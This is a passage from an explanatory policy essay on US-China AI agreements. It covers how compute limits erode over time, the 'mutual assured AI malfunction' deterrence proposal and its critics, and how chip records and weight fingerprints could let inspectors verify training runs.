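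A lead could also make an agreement safer for the side that has it. If China cheated and America took four months to find out, a seven-month lead would still leave America three months ahead. China would have no such protection if America cheated, which is another reason it might want compensation.

Any limit on compute would also weaken with time. At IFP's rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every 3.25 months. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 600 in two years, fewer than the November rule lets a Chinese company rent without a license. Research would slow if the agreement also restricted compute for experiments, but nobody could expect a fixed limit to last a decade. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about moratoriums and put more hope in joint safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union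 how its permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, worked. A country can share safety methods in the same way without a treaty or any need to check what its rival does with them.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would attack a rival's superintelligence project, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, only as a last resort, by missile. The threat would deter every government from starting one, including those in a coalition that considered itself careful.

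Critics doubt that this kind of deterrence would be stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. As AI helps companies repair their software, sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. If a rival starts hiding its work, a government might also bomb the wrong building. The threat deters only if every government understands it. Large data centres are the obvious targets, but better methods gradually make them less necessary. The proposal could still buy time, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider its main attraction.

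Sabotage also conflicts with the cautious coalition's plans. A site with no outside connection and eight layers of defence would keep out saboteurs as well as spies, removing the vulnerability this kind of deterrence depends on. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear missiles, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain open to retaliation. A similar treaty for computer security would be hard to write, because the same defences also keep out terrorists.

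The present policy is to talk with China while keeping the controls in place. Of the options, it would do the least harm if it failed, and it can lead to something more ambitious, but it does not slow anyone down.

### How controlled chips could help inspectors

An agreement would need much of what controls require, though the two are usually presented as rivals. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know how many chips each side has, where they are and what they are being used for. Exporters already record the number of chips, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would help establish where they are.

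In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, suggested a way for inspectors to check what a lab has trained. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short code that changes completely if the weights change at all. The lab would give the inspectors a record of its training runs, and they would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the saved fingerprints. If the lab had secretly trained something else, some of the fingerprints would not match its record.

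Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has two million chips and a forbidden training run uses 20,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors examine 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one was used in the forbidden run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

This works only for chips that the inspectors know about. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is right, China already has enough unrecorded chips for many forbidden runs. Chips made in China are another gap, because only Beijing has reliable records of how many Huawei makes. Export controls help verification when they produce good records, but hurt it when they push Chinese companies towards smugglers and domestic suppliers. A government that cared mainly about verification might allow more chip sales to China, provided each chip could report its location and what it was doing.

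Beijing would have to trust those chips, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door. Each country would also have to inspect the other, and the United States has about five times as much high-end compute as China. Chinese inspectors would be checking American-owned data centres full of American chips for signs of cheating, and they would probably insist on examining the chips' designs first.
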